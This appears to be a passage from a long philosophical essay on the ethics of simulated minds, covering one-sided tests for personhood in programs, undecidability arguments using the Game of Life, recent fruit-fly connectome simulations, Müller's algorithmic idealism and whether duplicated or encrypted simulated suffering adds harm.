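| The program is not a person | Correct and useful | Allowed, but holds back a harmless program |

The test's only errors must be wrong answers of "Don't know", because a wrong "Not a person" is so much worse. A wrong "Don't know" leads an operator to give up a harmless program or find another way to do the job, whereas an operator who wrongly gets "Not a person" may torture or delete someone with a clear conscience.

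A one-sided test also needs less philosophy. Operators can clear a program by showing that it lacks one thing every person must have, without knowing what would be sufficient for being a person. Yudkowsky says that in theory this means solving only half the problem of consciousness, but he doubts that anyone could solve half and stay confused about the rest. Operators can also combine several such tests. Since none of them ever clears a person, a program is safe if any one of them clears it.

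A test that always returns "Don't know" never makes the forbidden error, but it is useless. Yudkowsky admits he has only trivial tests. The 2012 forum post *Computation Hazards* suggests some easy cases, such as a program that squares the numbers from 1 to 100, or one that soon starts repeating itself. The repetition rule would clear a blinker in the Game of Life, but not Goucher's giant blinker, which also contains nobody, because it takes billions of ticks to repeat.

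### People created by a prediction

Yudkowsky worried less about people who build a simulated person on purpose than about an AI that creates one while trying to predict what humans will do. As predictions get better, the calculation may come to resemble the thing it predicts. Early astronomers predicted the planets' movements with cycles and epicycles that looked nothing like the solar system. Later astronomers used the law of gravity to calculate the motion of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and they discovered Neptune because the real Uranus strayed from the calculated path. In Arbital's example, a rough model of an aeroplane needs only its shape, weight and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to calculate how air flows over the wings.

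A model of a human being has to predict what she will say about her own experience as well as where she will walk. Yudkowsky imagines asking a very accurate model of himself whether it is conscious. It would answer that it seemed to be, for much the same reasons he would. The model could be a person without being Yudkowsky or even very like him.

A predictor may also try out a great many models and discard those that turn out to be wrong. If the models are people, discarding them kills them, and Yudkowsky suggests there could be trillions of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mindcrime" for this kind of harm, which happens within a machine's own computation.

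One objection is that a good predictor would use abstractions and never need to work through a whole person in detail. Yudkowsky replies that an abstract part of a model still has causal effects within it, and asks how anyone knows that such a model isn't conscious. His reply is a good reason for a test to return "Don't know", but little reason to think that the model is a person.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if someone asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none. The diary model shows that a machine can predict a good deal about a person without reproducing what goes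 on in her head, but also that this kind of imitation fails in situations unlike those in its data. Yudkowsky's worry is therefore strongest for a machine that has to predict people in circumstances nobody has recorded.

*Computation Hazards* also lists as a hazard programs that might produce people by trying every possible algorithm. A sceptical reader replied that no computer, even one that used the whole solar system, could try enough algorithms to reach a sentient one. The author agreed that the case was unrealistic. The danger comes mainly from searches that are directed in some way towards finding people.

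### A test that has to run the person

The simplest way to find out whether a program contains a person is to run it and ask, but if it does contain one, running it creates them before they can answer. *Computation Hazards* points out that subtler tests might also create a person, either by running parts of the program or by building a model of a person to compare it with.

In a comment on the LessWrong forum, Butnaru therefore added a requirement that the test must not commit the harm itself while evaluating a program. Since the test is also a program, another test would have to clear it first, and that test would need clearing too. The regress can stop if someone proves on paper that one simple test is safe. For example, a test that only measures the length of a program's code plainly contains nobody. But the more information about minds a test needs, the harder it is to prove safe. Handing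 the problem to a clever AI doesn't avoid this, because the AI would have to work out what consciousness is without simulating anything conscious.

Inspecting a program's memory without running it may reveal nothing. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) considers a simulated universe run under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on scrambled data without unscrambling it. The inhabitants would notice nothing odd. But if the operators lost the key, the simulation would look like random noise to them, and they could not read it without an enormous amount of extra computing. A test that cleared every program whose memory looked random would therefore miss the people in this one.

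### A person who appears only if a program halts

Even if we could recognise a person in any state of a Life grid, we might not be able to tell from the starting pattern whether one will ever appear.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can say, for every computer program, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. To apply this to people, take any program *p* and build a Life pattern as follows:

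1. Build a computer out of gliders and have it run *p*.
2. Next to it, put a universal constructor, a machine that builds other patterns by colliding gliders according to a recipe. Give it the recipe for the woman and her world.
3. Connect the two so that the constructor stays idle until the computer sends it a glider, which happens only when *p* halts.

```
p halts         →  the constructor starts      →  a person appears
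p never halts   →  the constructor stays idle  →  nobody ever appears
```

Suppose a procedure could correctly determine, for any starting pattern, whether a person would ever appear. We could then mechanically turn any program *p* into a Life pattern and apply the procedure to it, and the answer about the person would also tell us whether *p* halts. But Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. So no procedure can determine whether a person will ever appear for every starting pattern.

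Enthusiasts of Conway's Game of Life have already built most of the machinery. In 2009 Goucher combined a universal computer and a constructor in one pattern. According to LifeWiki's *Universal constructor*, a later design, finished in 2022, starts from only 15 gliders, or 75 live cells, whose positions encode the construction instructions. A pattern that would later build a city full of people could therefore start as 75 live cells scattered over an empty grid, and someone inspecting it then would find nothing like a brain.

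Gliders cannot build every pattern. Salo (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, found a stable pattern containing a part that can only come from itself, which means no glider collision could produce it. So the recipe has to build the woman from parts that gliders can make.

The other difficulty is that *p* might itself simulate a person while it runs, so a person could exist even if *p* never halts. We can avoid this by using only programs that search for whole-number solutions to a polynomial equation, trying one set of numbers after another and halting if they find a solution. Hardly anyone would think that adding and multiplying whole numbers creates a person. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no general procedure can determine which of these equations have solutions, so none can determine which of the programs halt.

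Mathematicians have proved similar results about simpler events. In *Explaining Emergence*, Zwirn (2023) notes that no algorithm can determine for every Life pattern whether it will eventually die out. A closer parallel is in *Impartial games emulating one-dimensional cellular automata and undecidability* (2012), which concerns rule 110, an automaton with a single row of cells. No algorithm can determine, for every starting row of the kind the paper considers, whether a given string of cells will ever appear.

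Some writers use a more general result called Rice's theorem. It holds that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all such functions have the property or none do. Wolpert uses it to show that no procedure can always determine whether one universe can simulate another. Prok (2016), in *Life, The Mind, and Everything*, applies it to detecting consciousness in machines. This is riskier because the theorem covers only properties that depend on what a program computes, not on how it computes it. A lookup table and a person might give the same outputs for the same inputs, so someone who thinks that only the person is conscious can't use the theorem directly. The argument from the constructor doesn't have this problem, because if *p* never halts, the person is never built.

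These results still allow many useful tests. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses that Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program but does not prevent us from settling particular cases. *Survival Strategies* (2008) quotes Byron Cook, who led a project on proving that programs halt, as saying that a future tool might succeed for 99.9% of the programs people write.

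Yudkowsky's test is also possible in principle, because it may return "Don't know". But it can't clear every harmless pattern. If it did, "Don't know" would always mean that a person would eventually appear, and the test would be the procedure that cannot exist. It must fail to clear infinitely many harmless patterns, because someone could fix a finite number of failures by listing them in the test. For the same reason, Arbital warns against clearing a whole class of programs if the class is Turing-complete. Even in a simulation of gravity, which seems safe, an enormous system of orbiting bodies might form a computer that is running a person.

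### Running the pattern to find out

An operator who only wants to know what will happen in the next million ticks can always find out by running the pattern for that long and looking. Nothing in Life can affect a cell more than one step away in a single tick, so only a finite part of the grid matters.

The check is also possible in principle on a finite board, however long the board runs. Such a board has only finitely many possible states, so it must eventually repeat one, and after that nothing new can happen. Real computers are finite too, so the halting argument never strictly applies to them. In practice, though, the check might take very long. Even a ten-by-ten board has about 10³⁰ possible states. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that deciding whether a Life population dies out within a bounded region is PSPACE-complete. This means it is as hard as any problem a computer can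 solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a method that is always quick.

Running the pattern to check it can also cause the harm that the check was supposed to prevent. Suppose the woman would appear at tick 1,000,000 and burn her hand 50,000 ticks later. An operator who runs the pattern to the end and then decides that nobody should ever run it will already have caused the burn. Stopping as soon as she appears would spare her the burn, but the operator would then have a person to make decisions about. Stopping in time also depends on recognising her soon enough.

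It would be better to calculate the result without going through the steps in between. Some systems may not allow this, a property researchers call computational irreducibility. Zwirn defines a process as irreducible if every method of calculating its result has to go through steps close to those of the process itself. An accurate check on an irreducible world would then closely resemble that world, perhaps including the people in it. But Zwirn says nobody has proved that even rule 110, a simple cellular automaton, is irreducible in this strict sense, so we can't assume that shortcuts are impossible.

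Some programs for running Conway's Game of Life, such as Hashlife, can already skip many ticks by reusing stored results. In *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, the computer scientist John Regehr thinks that an inhabitant could not feel such a jump, because the rules of her world would be unchanged. He then asks about a program that jumps straight from the starting pattern to the world's final, unchanging state. If that also counts as running the inhabitants, it is hard to see why we need to run anything; otherwise, we have to say how large a jump is too large.

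The operator probably couldn't use Hashlife to look ahead harmlessly in any case. The program has to compute what happens in each new kind of region before it can reuse the result. The woman's first burn would be new, so the program would have to compute it in at least some detail.

### What the worm and fly models contain

Nobody has simulated anything like the woman, but researchers have simulated much smaller nervous systems. A test that detects only people would miss a simulated worm or fly even if it was in agony, so a test for possible victims has to cover any program that might contain something sentient. It is uncertain whether even living flies are sentient. The PhilPapers survey found that philosophers disagree, and UC San Diego (2022) reports experiments in which flies showed attention, working memory and abilities resembling conscious awareness.

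The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues count about 6,200 synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects another. Models of the worm now connect simulated neurons to a simulated body and surroundings, and reproduce some basic behaviour. But researchers have recorded only about half of the worm's neurons at single-cell resolution, so they can't check a model against the whole living system.

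A complete map of a brain's wiring, called a connectome, doesn't supply what is missing. Jakob Macke, who helped build a model of how flies detect motion, told Michigan Public (2024) that a map shows the routes information could take, but not which one it takes. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long the signal takes, or the electrical properties of the neurons.

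Philip Shiu and colleagues filled these gaps in the simplest possible way when they modelled an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. Their model has about 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. According to Mineault, they gave every neuron the same threshold, the same delay and the same other settings. They calculated the strength of each connection from the map:

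```
strength from neuron j to neuron i  =  ± (number of synapses from j to i) × W
```

The sign is plus if neuron j excites other neurons and minus if it inhibits them. *W* is a single number for the whole brain, found by trial and error.

The model is crude, but when Shiu and colleagues stimulated its sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and are needed to start feeding. It also identified circuits involved in grooming. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an article otherwise critical of claims about simulated flies, calls this a striking demonstration of how much wiring alone can tell us.

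Futurism reports that the model predicted a simulated fly's motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. But the 2024 model had no body, and its published tests were about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, so the figure is at most a success rate for predictions like these. It doesn't measure how closely the rest of the simulated brain matches a living one, or how likely the model is to feel anything.

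The model can't learn or form lasting memories, because its connection strengths never change. An operator could stimulate the same neurons a thousand times and the model would respond the same way the last time as the first. The map also lacks anything the original fly had stored in the strength of its synapses.

### A fly in a borrowed body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Its co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross said the video showed a copy of a biological brain making a body move. The brain was based on Shiu's model (Shiu works for Eon), and the body was NeuroMechFly, which other researchers had made from scans of a real fly.

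The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* points out that the new part was the link between the brain and the body, and that Eon had not released this link. A simulated brain produces patterns of firing, which the link has to turn into movements of six legs. If most of the skill of walking is in the link, we can learn little about the brain from the walking. Some neuroscientists objected strongly to the claim that Eon had "uploaded" a fly, and *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that some accused the company of gross misrepresentation.

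Two weeks after Eon's announcement, other researchers showed how little lifelike movement proves. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes a neural network they based on a worm's connectome that could control a fly's body. A worm has no legs, so its wiring can hardly contain instructions for walking on six. With enough training, a network can make a body walk even if its wiring comes from a different animal. The way Eon's fly rubs its feet is therefore little reason to feel sorry for it.

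### Flies that play computer games

In September 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus released a map of a male fruit fly's central nervous system. It covers about 166,000 neurons, including those in the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, says hundreds of demonstrations followed. People connected the map to Super Mario 64 and to Beat Saber, a game in which players move in time to music. Another demonstration was a fly that lived on a computer desktop.

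A version of the shooting game Doom is the closest case to deliberate harm to the simulated fly. According to Gizmodo (2026), each frame of the game stimulates the simulated sensory neurons, and the resulting activity controls the player. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells as reinforcement. In living flies, these cells help signal punishment.

A functionalist should judge whether this is as cruel as it sounds by what the signal does in the simulation. In a living fly, the signal changes the strength of synapses, which makes the fly avoid whatever came before it. If nothing like that happens in the model, two simulated cells fire more often but the signal doesn't act as a punishment, even if the numbers representing those cells in memory are labeled "dopamine cell".

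Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine do not use the fly's own wiring, its connectome, for every step from sensing to acting. The Beat Saber fly had been trained so heavily on one piece of music that it could not play others, and it hardly used what it saw. Other projects put a flexible learning program on top of the connectome, or trained the connectome itself until it gave the desired result, and almost any network would have worked as well in its place.

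This is good evidence that nobody has copied a fly, but it doesn't quite establish that the simulations feel nothing. To meet the standards of Yudkowsky's test, Mineault would need to identify a feature that every sentient being must have and that the models lack. A complete loop from sensing to acting doesn't qualify, because a paralysed person can be in pain. Learning doesn't qualify either, because people who can't form new memories still suffer. Mineault is still very probably right. The models reproduce a few circuits roughly, and nobody has shown that they have whatever organisation makes a living fly feel anything, if flies do feel. Anyone who thinks consciousness depends on the hardware or on living matter has further reasons to agree with him.

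Such reassurance may not last. Gizmodo reports that Eon believes a perfect simulation of a human brain would be conscious, and creating one is the company's long-term goal.

Matt Webb, a technology writer, also thinks the fly connectome is unlikely to be sentient, yet the games make him uneasy. He thinks sentience comes in degrees, with humans well up the scale, ants barely on it and rocks off it. The connectome comes from a living animal, and he believes its pattern captures something essential about the fly. He also thinks there is a small chance that future sentient software will descend from it. The lack of respect troubles him most. He asks what people will do with a connectome from a cat or a human baby if they treat a fly's as a toy.

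Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop. He eats meat and accepts animal testing, and he says it would be absurd to protect a simulated fly more strictly than the countless real flies that scientists have bred and killed. He wants people to start practising respect and gratitude while little is at stake. His unease is mainly about the habits of the people running the simulations, so it would remain even if a perfect test showed that none of these simulated flies could be harmed.

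### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

Brain size gives some idea of how far these models are from a person. The neuron counts and the extent of the wiring maps come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | A human brain has | Wiring mapped by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | 290 million times as many | All of it, in several worms |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | 860,000 times as many | Whole brains imaged, with corrections under way |
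| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | 610,000 times as many | All of it, in a female brain and a male central nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1,200 times as many | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | | About a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain |

Wissner-Gross says that if a fly's brain can work in a simulated body, simulating a mouse's is only a matter of scale. Zanichelli and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Nobody has recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once. Researchers have come closest with zebrafish larvae, recording about 80% of the brain, but most such recordings are too slow to catch individual firings and last only minutes or hours. Researchers seldom have a recording and a wiring map from the same individual. The maps mostly lack information about molecules, which affect how strong a synapse is and how easily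 a neuron fires. Models usually leave out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave.

Researchers also have no agreed standard for judging a brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues propose that, at a minimum, a model should include at least 95% of the neurons, map the synapses and cell types accurately, and work on the timescale at which neurons fire. Shiu, who co-wrote that report and owns shares in Eon, built a model in 2024 that seems to fall short of this minimum because it gave every neuron the same properties. A model that met the minimum could still be a poor copy.

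Computing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take one to three million gigabytes of memory and about 10¹⁹ operations a second. Researchers have already run simulations approaching that scale on large clusters of processors, using very simplified neurons, to test whether the hardware could handle them. A test that only counted neurons would rate one of these simulations as more concerning than any simulated fly, although it copies nobody's brain.

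The count could also make an operator too confident. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details a faithful emulation needs, and their report leaves consciousness aside. A predictor of the kind Yudkowsky describes might contain no simulated neurons, so a test for simulated brains would have nothing to count.

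## Counting harm when a simulation is fixed in advance, repeated or copied

Suppose an operator has a starting pattern for the Game of Life and knows, without running it, that it leads to the woman and her hot pan. The rule and the pattern already determine every later grid, so running the program would only work out those grids, as a calculator works out a sum. Does pressing "run" then harm anyone?

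An act can be harmful even if its outcome is fixed in advance. A doctor may know exactly how a drug would burn a patient, but the drug burns the patient only if the doctor gives it. Likewise, the rule of Life determines only what would happen to the woman if someone ran the pattern. To conclude that running it harms nobody, we also have to believe that doing so makes her life no more real than it already was. The novelist Greg Egan and the physicist Markus Müller have each worked out a version of this idea.

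### The dust theory

In Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham makes a brain emulation of himself, called a Copy, and runs its moments out of order without the Copy noticing. Durham concludes that the order and place of the moments don't matter. He thinks events scattered like dust across the universe would make up a life as long as they fitted together, even if nobody ran anything. He later puts his customers' Copies in an enormous cellular automaton, runs it for a minute or two and deletes it, confident that the Copies will live on.

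Egan admits in *The Dust Theory*, a page of answers to readers, that Durham's experiments prove nothing, because the Copy's starting state fixes what it will remember and report, however anyone carries out the computation. Some readers object that a series of states can be conscious only if each state causes the next. Egan replies that, on the dust theory, causality is only a correlation between states. But a functionalist who denies that a film of the woman's burn computes anything should also deny that the dust does, because changing one scattered event would not change the others.

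Egan doesn't take the theory very seriously, though he knows of no purely logical refutation. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained observers were real, observers surrounded by chaos would outnumber those in a world with uniform laws by billions to one. Our world is far more orderly than this would lead us to expect. He also regrets having treated the evolution of intelligent life in a simulation so uncritically in the novel, a regret that makes sense only if running the simulation matters, because billions of sentient creatures would suffer and die along the way.

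### Müller's closed simulations

Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, defends a theory that does predict an orderly world. It starts from a person's experiences and derives the world from them:

1. Write down everything in the woman at one moment, including her memories and unconscious information, as a string of 0s and 1s called *x*. On Müller's theory she is this string, and any number of brains or computers may represent it.
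2. A basic law gives the chance of each state she might be in next. The chance depends only on *x*.
3. The law favours whatever a perfect reasoner who knew *x* would predict. To make this exact, imagine feeding random coin tosses to a universal computer as its program. *M*(*x*) is the chance that the computer's output begins with *x*.

```
M(x)      =  sum of 2^(−length of p), over programs p whose output begins with x
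P(b | x)  =  M(xb) / M(x)      the chance that the next bit is b
```

Short programs count most in this sum. Suppose there were only two programs, one of 100 bits that produces *x* followed by a burn, and one of 110 bits that produces *x* followed by no burn. The burn would then be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely as no burn.

A long and orderly set of memories tends to have one short explanation, which is a world with simple laws. The person will therefore probably go on having the experiences of someone in that world. This is how Müller avoids Egan's objection about chaos.

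Müller then considers a closed simulation, which takes in no data from outside. If the woman has lived in it long enough, the best explanation of her state is her own world's program. The program's length and output are mathematical facts, like the digits of pi, so her chance of being in pain next is the same whether or not anyone runs it. Müller says that running the program "merely displays" her world, and compares the operator to someone watching a war documentary, who does nothing to the soldiers in it.

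By the same reasoning, starting a closed simulation doesn't create anyone, and stopping it doesn't kill anyone. Müller's later *Algorithmic idealism* (2024) compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo, and mentions the similarity to Egan's dust theory.

The chance that the operator will see the woman burn her hand may also differ from her own chance of feeling the burn. Müller calls her a "probabilistic zombie" if the two chances are very different. This happens when her state contains too little information for even a perfect reasoner to work out the laws of her world. The operator may then be certain to see the burn, while whoever is in state *x* will almost certainly experience something else. Unlike Chalmers's zombies, these zombies may be conscious, so *Algorithmic idealism* renames them "changelings". If the woman was conscious before the burn, the woman on the screen afterwards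 is conscious too and remembers the same past, but she is a very unlikely continuation of the earlier woman.

Müller's verdict on torturing a simulated person depends on which of these cases applies.

| Simulation | Burn on the screen | Her own chance of a burn | Müller's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, and her state is still very simple | Certain | Probably very low | Acceptable, because she is a probabilistic zombie |
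| Closed, and she has lived there for a long time | Certain | High | Acceptable, because her chance would be as high if nobody ran it |
| Open, with operators who often intervene or talk to her | Certain | High, and dependent on what they do | Real torture |

In an open simulation, the best explanation of a simulated person's states has to include the operators, so the operators' choices affect what she is likely to feel. Müller advises leaving simulated people alone or else being nice to them.

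### Surprise visits and hand-built worlds

Much of this goes beyond what Müller has proved. The 2026 revision of Sienicki's *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) separates the theorems from the rest. One theorem shows that if a computable process generates a stream of data, ideal induction eventually learns its probabilities. Müller's results build on this, using a model in which strings only grow, so nobody ever forgets anything. The claim that induction governs what people actually experience is an assumption. Sienicki adds that a law about someone's next experience doesn't determine who has moral standing, so it can't show by itself that ending a simulation is harmless.

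It is also unclear what Müller's probabilities are chances of. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate this in *Realism about the external world*. The philosopher Kelvin McQueen asks us to imagine talking to a relative who, by bad luck, moves into some very improbable state while we go on seeing an ordinary conversation. If selves jump from string to string, we seem to be left talking to an empty body, but if there are no selves, it is unclear who or what makes the move. Müller answers that physicists use quantum probabilities successfully without agreeing on what they mean, and that he treats the question "What will happen to me next?" as basic.

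This may be enough to make predictions, but not to excuse an operator. Even when the woman is very unlikely to feel the burn, somebody on the screen is burned, and Müller gives no reason to doubt that this person is conscious. To excuse the operator, we would need to know in what sense that person's pain is rarer or matters less.

The theory also has strange implications for interference. *Algorithmic idealism* describes an operator who puts a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to the house of Charlie, an inhabitant of a closed simulation. Nothing in Charlie's state would lead a perfect reasoner to expect a rabbit, so Charlie will probably go on living in a world without one, and a changeling will see it instead. By the same reasoning, if the operator intervenes once, without warning, to heat a pan that would have stayed cold, the woman will probably never feel the burn. An operator who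 tortures her once by surprise would then do less wrong than one who intervenes often. Moving a hot pan away by surprise would likewise help only a changeling.

Müller's excuse may also cover very few simulated people, because it depends on the woman's world having a short program. If a creator copies a living brain into Life, the starting pattern contains a vast amount of data from our world, and the shortest explanation of her memories is probably our world with the creator in it. The simulation would then be open in the way that matters to Müller, even if nobody changed it after the start. The excuse fits best where a person has evolved from a simple beginning, but a person is so unlikely to appear in Life by chance that anyone who makes one will probably have to build or copy her.

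### If every history exists anyway

The pure dust theory has a worse consequence, which is that there seems to be no reason to rescue anyone. If every mathematically possible history is equally real, the woman burns her hand in one history and a friend moves the pan away in another, whatever the operator does. Outside simulations too, a passer-by pulls a drowning child out of a pond in some histories and walks on in others, and no decision changes which histories exist. Egan considers this problem for his characters and answers that human nature would keep many people acting as before, but this only explains why they would go on trying and doesn't give them a reason to.

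One reply is that histories have different weights, which our acts can change. Müller says that beating someone up raises that person's chance of suffering, because attacker and victim belong to the same world and the best explanation of the victim's states includes both. The same would be true of a murderer and his victims in a Life grid. This reply preserves most of ordinary morality, but it gives the operator of a closed simulation little reason to hold back. *Algorithmic idealism* accepts that running one adds something, because "our world with her simulation in it" is a further explanation of the woman's states, but calls the change unimaginably tiny.

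Suppose the program for her world has 1,000 bits, and a program for our world that also locates her in the operator's computer has 1,500. Running the simulation then adds only about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, of the original weight. If her world were hand-built and took billions of bits to describe by itself, the program for our world might be shorter, and running the simulation could supply most of the weight. The operator's guilt would therefore depend on how briefly someone could describe her world, even if her pain were the same in both cases.

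The other reply is that only physical events count. Pain occurs only when a physical process carries out the computation, so a mathematical truth about what would hurt someone does not itself hurt anyone. This gives the operator a straightforward reason not to press "run". But anyone who holds this view has to explain what a physical world has that a purely mathematical one lacks. In the mathematical description of a history that nobody runs, the woman still insists that she is real, and her reasons have exactly the same structure as ours.

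Restricting morality to physical events may not remove the original problem either. Bostrom points out that the universe may well be infinite. If it is, random processes will almost certainly produce every possible human brain state somewhere, so every possible human pain will physically occur whatever we do. We then have a reason to prevent one of these pains only if things are worse when the same pain occurs again.

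### The same hour, a thousand times

Bostrom distinguishes two views about brains in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication holds that two such brains have two experiences, while Unification holds that they share one. Bostrom asks us to imagine that someone is about to copy a brain in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so pain is no reason to object to making it. He finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

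He also argues that Unification would undermine science in a very large universe. We measure the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, but in such a universe some observers with faulty instruments will measure 3.1. We can trust our reading because observers who get it right are far more common. But Unification counts each exact experience only once, however many people have it, so the correct readings would no longer outnumber the mistaken ones.

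Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, considers a case in which the simulated lives are good. Several 21-year-olds are dying, and we can scan their brains and give them good lives as emulations. We can run one life of one patient, Alice, many times, or run a different patient each time. The emulations are deterministic and isolated, so Alice's runs are identical and none of them affects anybody else. Kent sees no reason to care whether the runs happen at the same time or one after another, but describes the intuition that later runs add no value ("replication futility") and the intuition that they add less value than new lives would ("replication inferiority"). Someone can accept futility without accepting Unification, by holding that each run is a separate experience but that repeating it has no value.

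Kent finds it hard to resist the view that a universe with a billion identical Alices is inferior to one with a billion different people. It seems less interesting, and it seems unfair to give Alice every life and the others none. Neither reason applies well to agony. Pain doesn't have to be interesting to be bad, and making one person suffer every time is no fairer than spreading the suffering among many. So someone could agree with Kent about happy lives and still count every repeated hour of torture as further harm.

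In *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, Tomasik offers the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, which holds that two versions of your brain deserve equal moral weight if you couldn't tell from the inside which one you were. If the same hour of a woman's life is simulated 1,000 times, she can't tell which run she is in, so every run has equal weight. This counts against the view that each repeat matters less than the one before. But the criterion doesn't determine how much the runs count in total, since they would have equal weight whether each counted as an hour or as a thousandth of an hour.

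By 2016 Tomasik thought the criterion was inadequate, partly because you can't ask "which one you are" without already assuming how many of you there are. He suggested instead giving equal weight to every clear physical instance of your brain. If each instance counts as much as it would alone, repeated suffering adds up.

Suppose an operator runs the woman's hour of agony 1,000 times without changing anything.

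| View | Total agony that counts |
|---|---|
| Duplication, with every experience counted in full | 1,000 hours |
| Unification, or replication futility | 1 hour |
| Replication inferiority, if each run counts half as much as the one before | Just under 2 hours |

After the first run, an operator who accepts Duplication has 999 hours of agony to prevent, while one who accepts Unification has no reason to stop. Duplication seems the better view, because the first run doesn't make the pan hurt less in the second. But each run has to compute the hour again. A program that computed it once and then looked up the stored result 999 times would add little or no agony, according to accounts that deny experience to lookup tables.

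### Changing one cell

Now suppose that the operator adds one live cell to half of the 1,000 runs. The effect depends on where the cell is.

If the stray cell is far out in empty space, it has no live neighbours and dies at the next tick, so the woman's life is the same in every run. Duplication still gives 1,000 hours of agony, and Unification gives one if it compares experiences. If Unification compared whole grids, it would give two, so a cell that never affected her would double her agony.

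Now suppose the cell makes a kitchen wall look slightly darker to her in the second half of the hour. Duplication again gives 1,000 hours. Under Unification, there is one experience for the first 30 minutes and two for the last 30, which makes 90 minutes. If each of the 500 altered runs had its own shade, there would be 501 different experiences in the second half and a total of 251 hours. It is hard to believe that slight differences in the shade of a wall could change the amount of agony so much.

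Kent avoids such jumps by assuming that small changes to a life make only small changes to its value. If identical runs count as one, nearly identical runs count as little more than one, and the total stays close to an hour. But we would then need to measure how alike two lives are, and the measure would apply outside simulations too. Kent asks whether the lives of two worker ants of the same species are very different, and thinks a large enough population might contain human lives similar enough to raise the same question.

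In the last case, the cell hits a glider, the disturbance spreads, and in 500 runs the woman never touches the pan. Under Duplication, there are now 500 hours of agony, so the change has prevented half of it. Under Unification, there is still one hour, because the other 500 runs are identical and contain the burn, so the change has not reduced the agony at all.

### Splitting one computer into two

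Duplication has its own difficulty, which is to say when one computer becomes two. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that is running a conscious mind:

1. Current flows along each wire.
2. Someone imagines a flat surface running lengthways through the wire, which no current happens to cross.
3. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation into that place.
4. Someone pulls the two halves of the wire apart.

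Splitting every part this way produces two complete computers running the same program, and therefore two experiences. Imagining a dividing surface can't create an experience, and moving the two insulated halves apart shouldn't either. Bostrom concludes that the second experience begins when the insulation goes in. Before then, if one half were blocked, current could have crossed into the other. Once insulated, each half would respond to a disturbance independently.

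An operator could therefore double the woman's agony by dividing the wires with sheets of plastic, without changing how the current flows. Tomasik reports that many people reject this because she wouldn't notice the insulation. That objection isn't decisive, because neither of two separate women would notice having a twin. Maudlin's argument about Olympia is a stronger objection. If idle machinery can't affect whether there is a toothache, it is hard to see how blocking a path that no current takes could affect how many toothaches there are. Kent uses the divided wires to argue against doubling, suggesting that there may be no sharp difference between one run and several.

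Bostrom accepts that duplication can be partial. Copying a single logic gate adds no experience, because a gate is too simple to support any. But if a large enough part of the computer stays split for long enough, part of the experience exists twice. If the whole machine were split for the last 30 minutes of the woman's hour, there would be an hour and a half of agony. The abstract of *Quantity of experience*, the published version of his argument, makes the stronger claim that a computer with unreliable parts can produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

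### Agony that nobody can read

Suppose the woman's world runs under fully homomorphic encryption, like Wolpert's simulated universe. *Cryptographic life*, a forum post, describes how a customer could use such encryption to have someone else run a program and return an answer only the customer can read. An operator could scramble a Life grid one cell at a time and apply the Life rule to the scrambled cells. The operator would know the machine was running Life, but couldn't tell live cells from dead ones, or a woman in agony from random debris.

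In the forum discussion *Morality of Doing Simulations Is Not Coherent*, one contributor says that an encrypted brain still runs the same program and so has the same experiences. A functionalist has good reason to agree, because replacing a scrambled live cell with a scrambled dead one would change the cells around it as the rule requires. Nothing like that is true of Putnam's rock. On this view, an hour of encrypted agony counts as an hour of agony. If the operator also ran the grid unscrambled, the total would be two hours under Duplication and one under Unification.

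The scrambled simulation may still fail Kanai and Ma's requirement that a computation's states be the machine's own, and not groupings that exist only in an observer's codebook. A live cell can have an enormous number of scrambled forms, and nobody can tell them from the forms of a dead cell without the key, which looks rather like a codebook. But if the woman's pain depended on the key, and the only copy were on a memory stick in another building, crushing the stick would end her pain without changing anything in the computer. That is as hard to believe as Maudlin's example of a toothache that depends on a disconnected machine.

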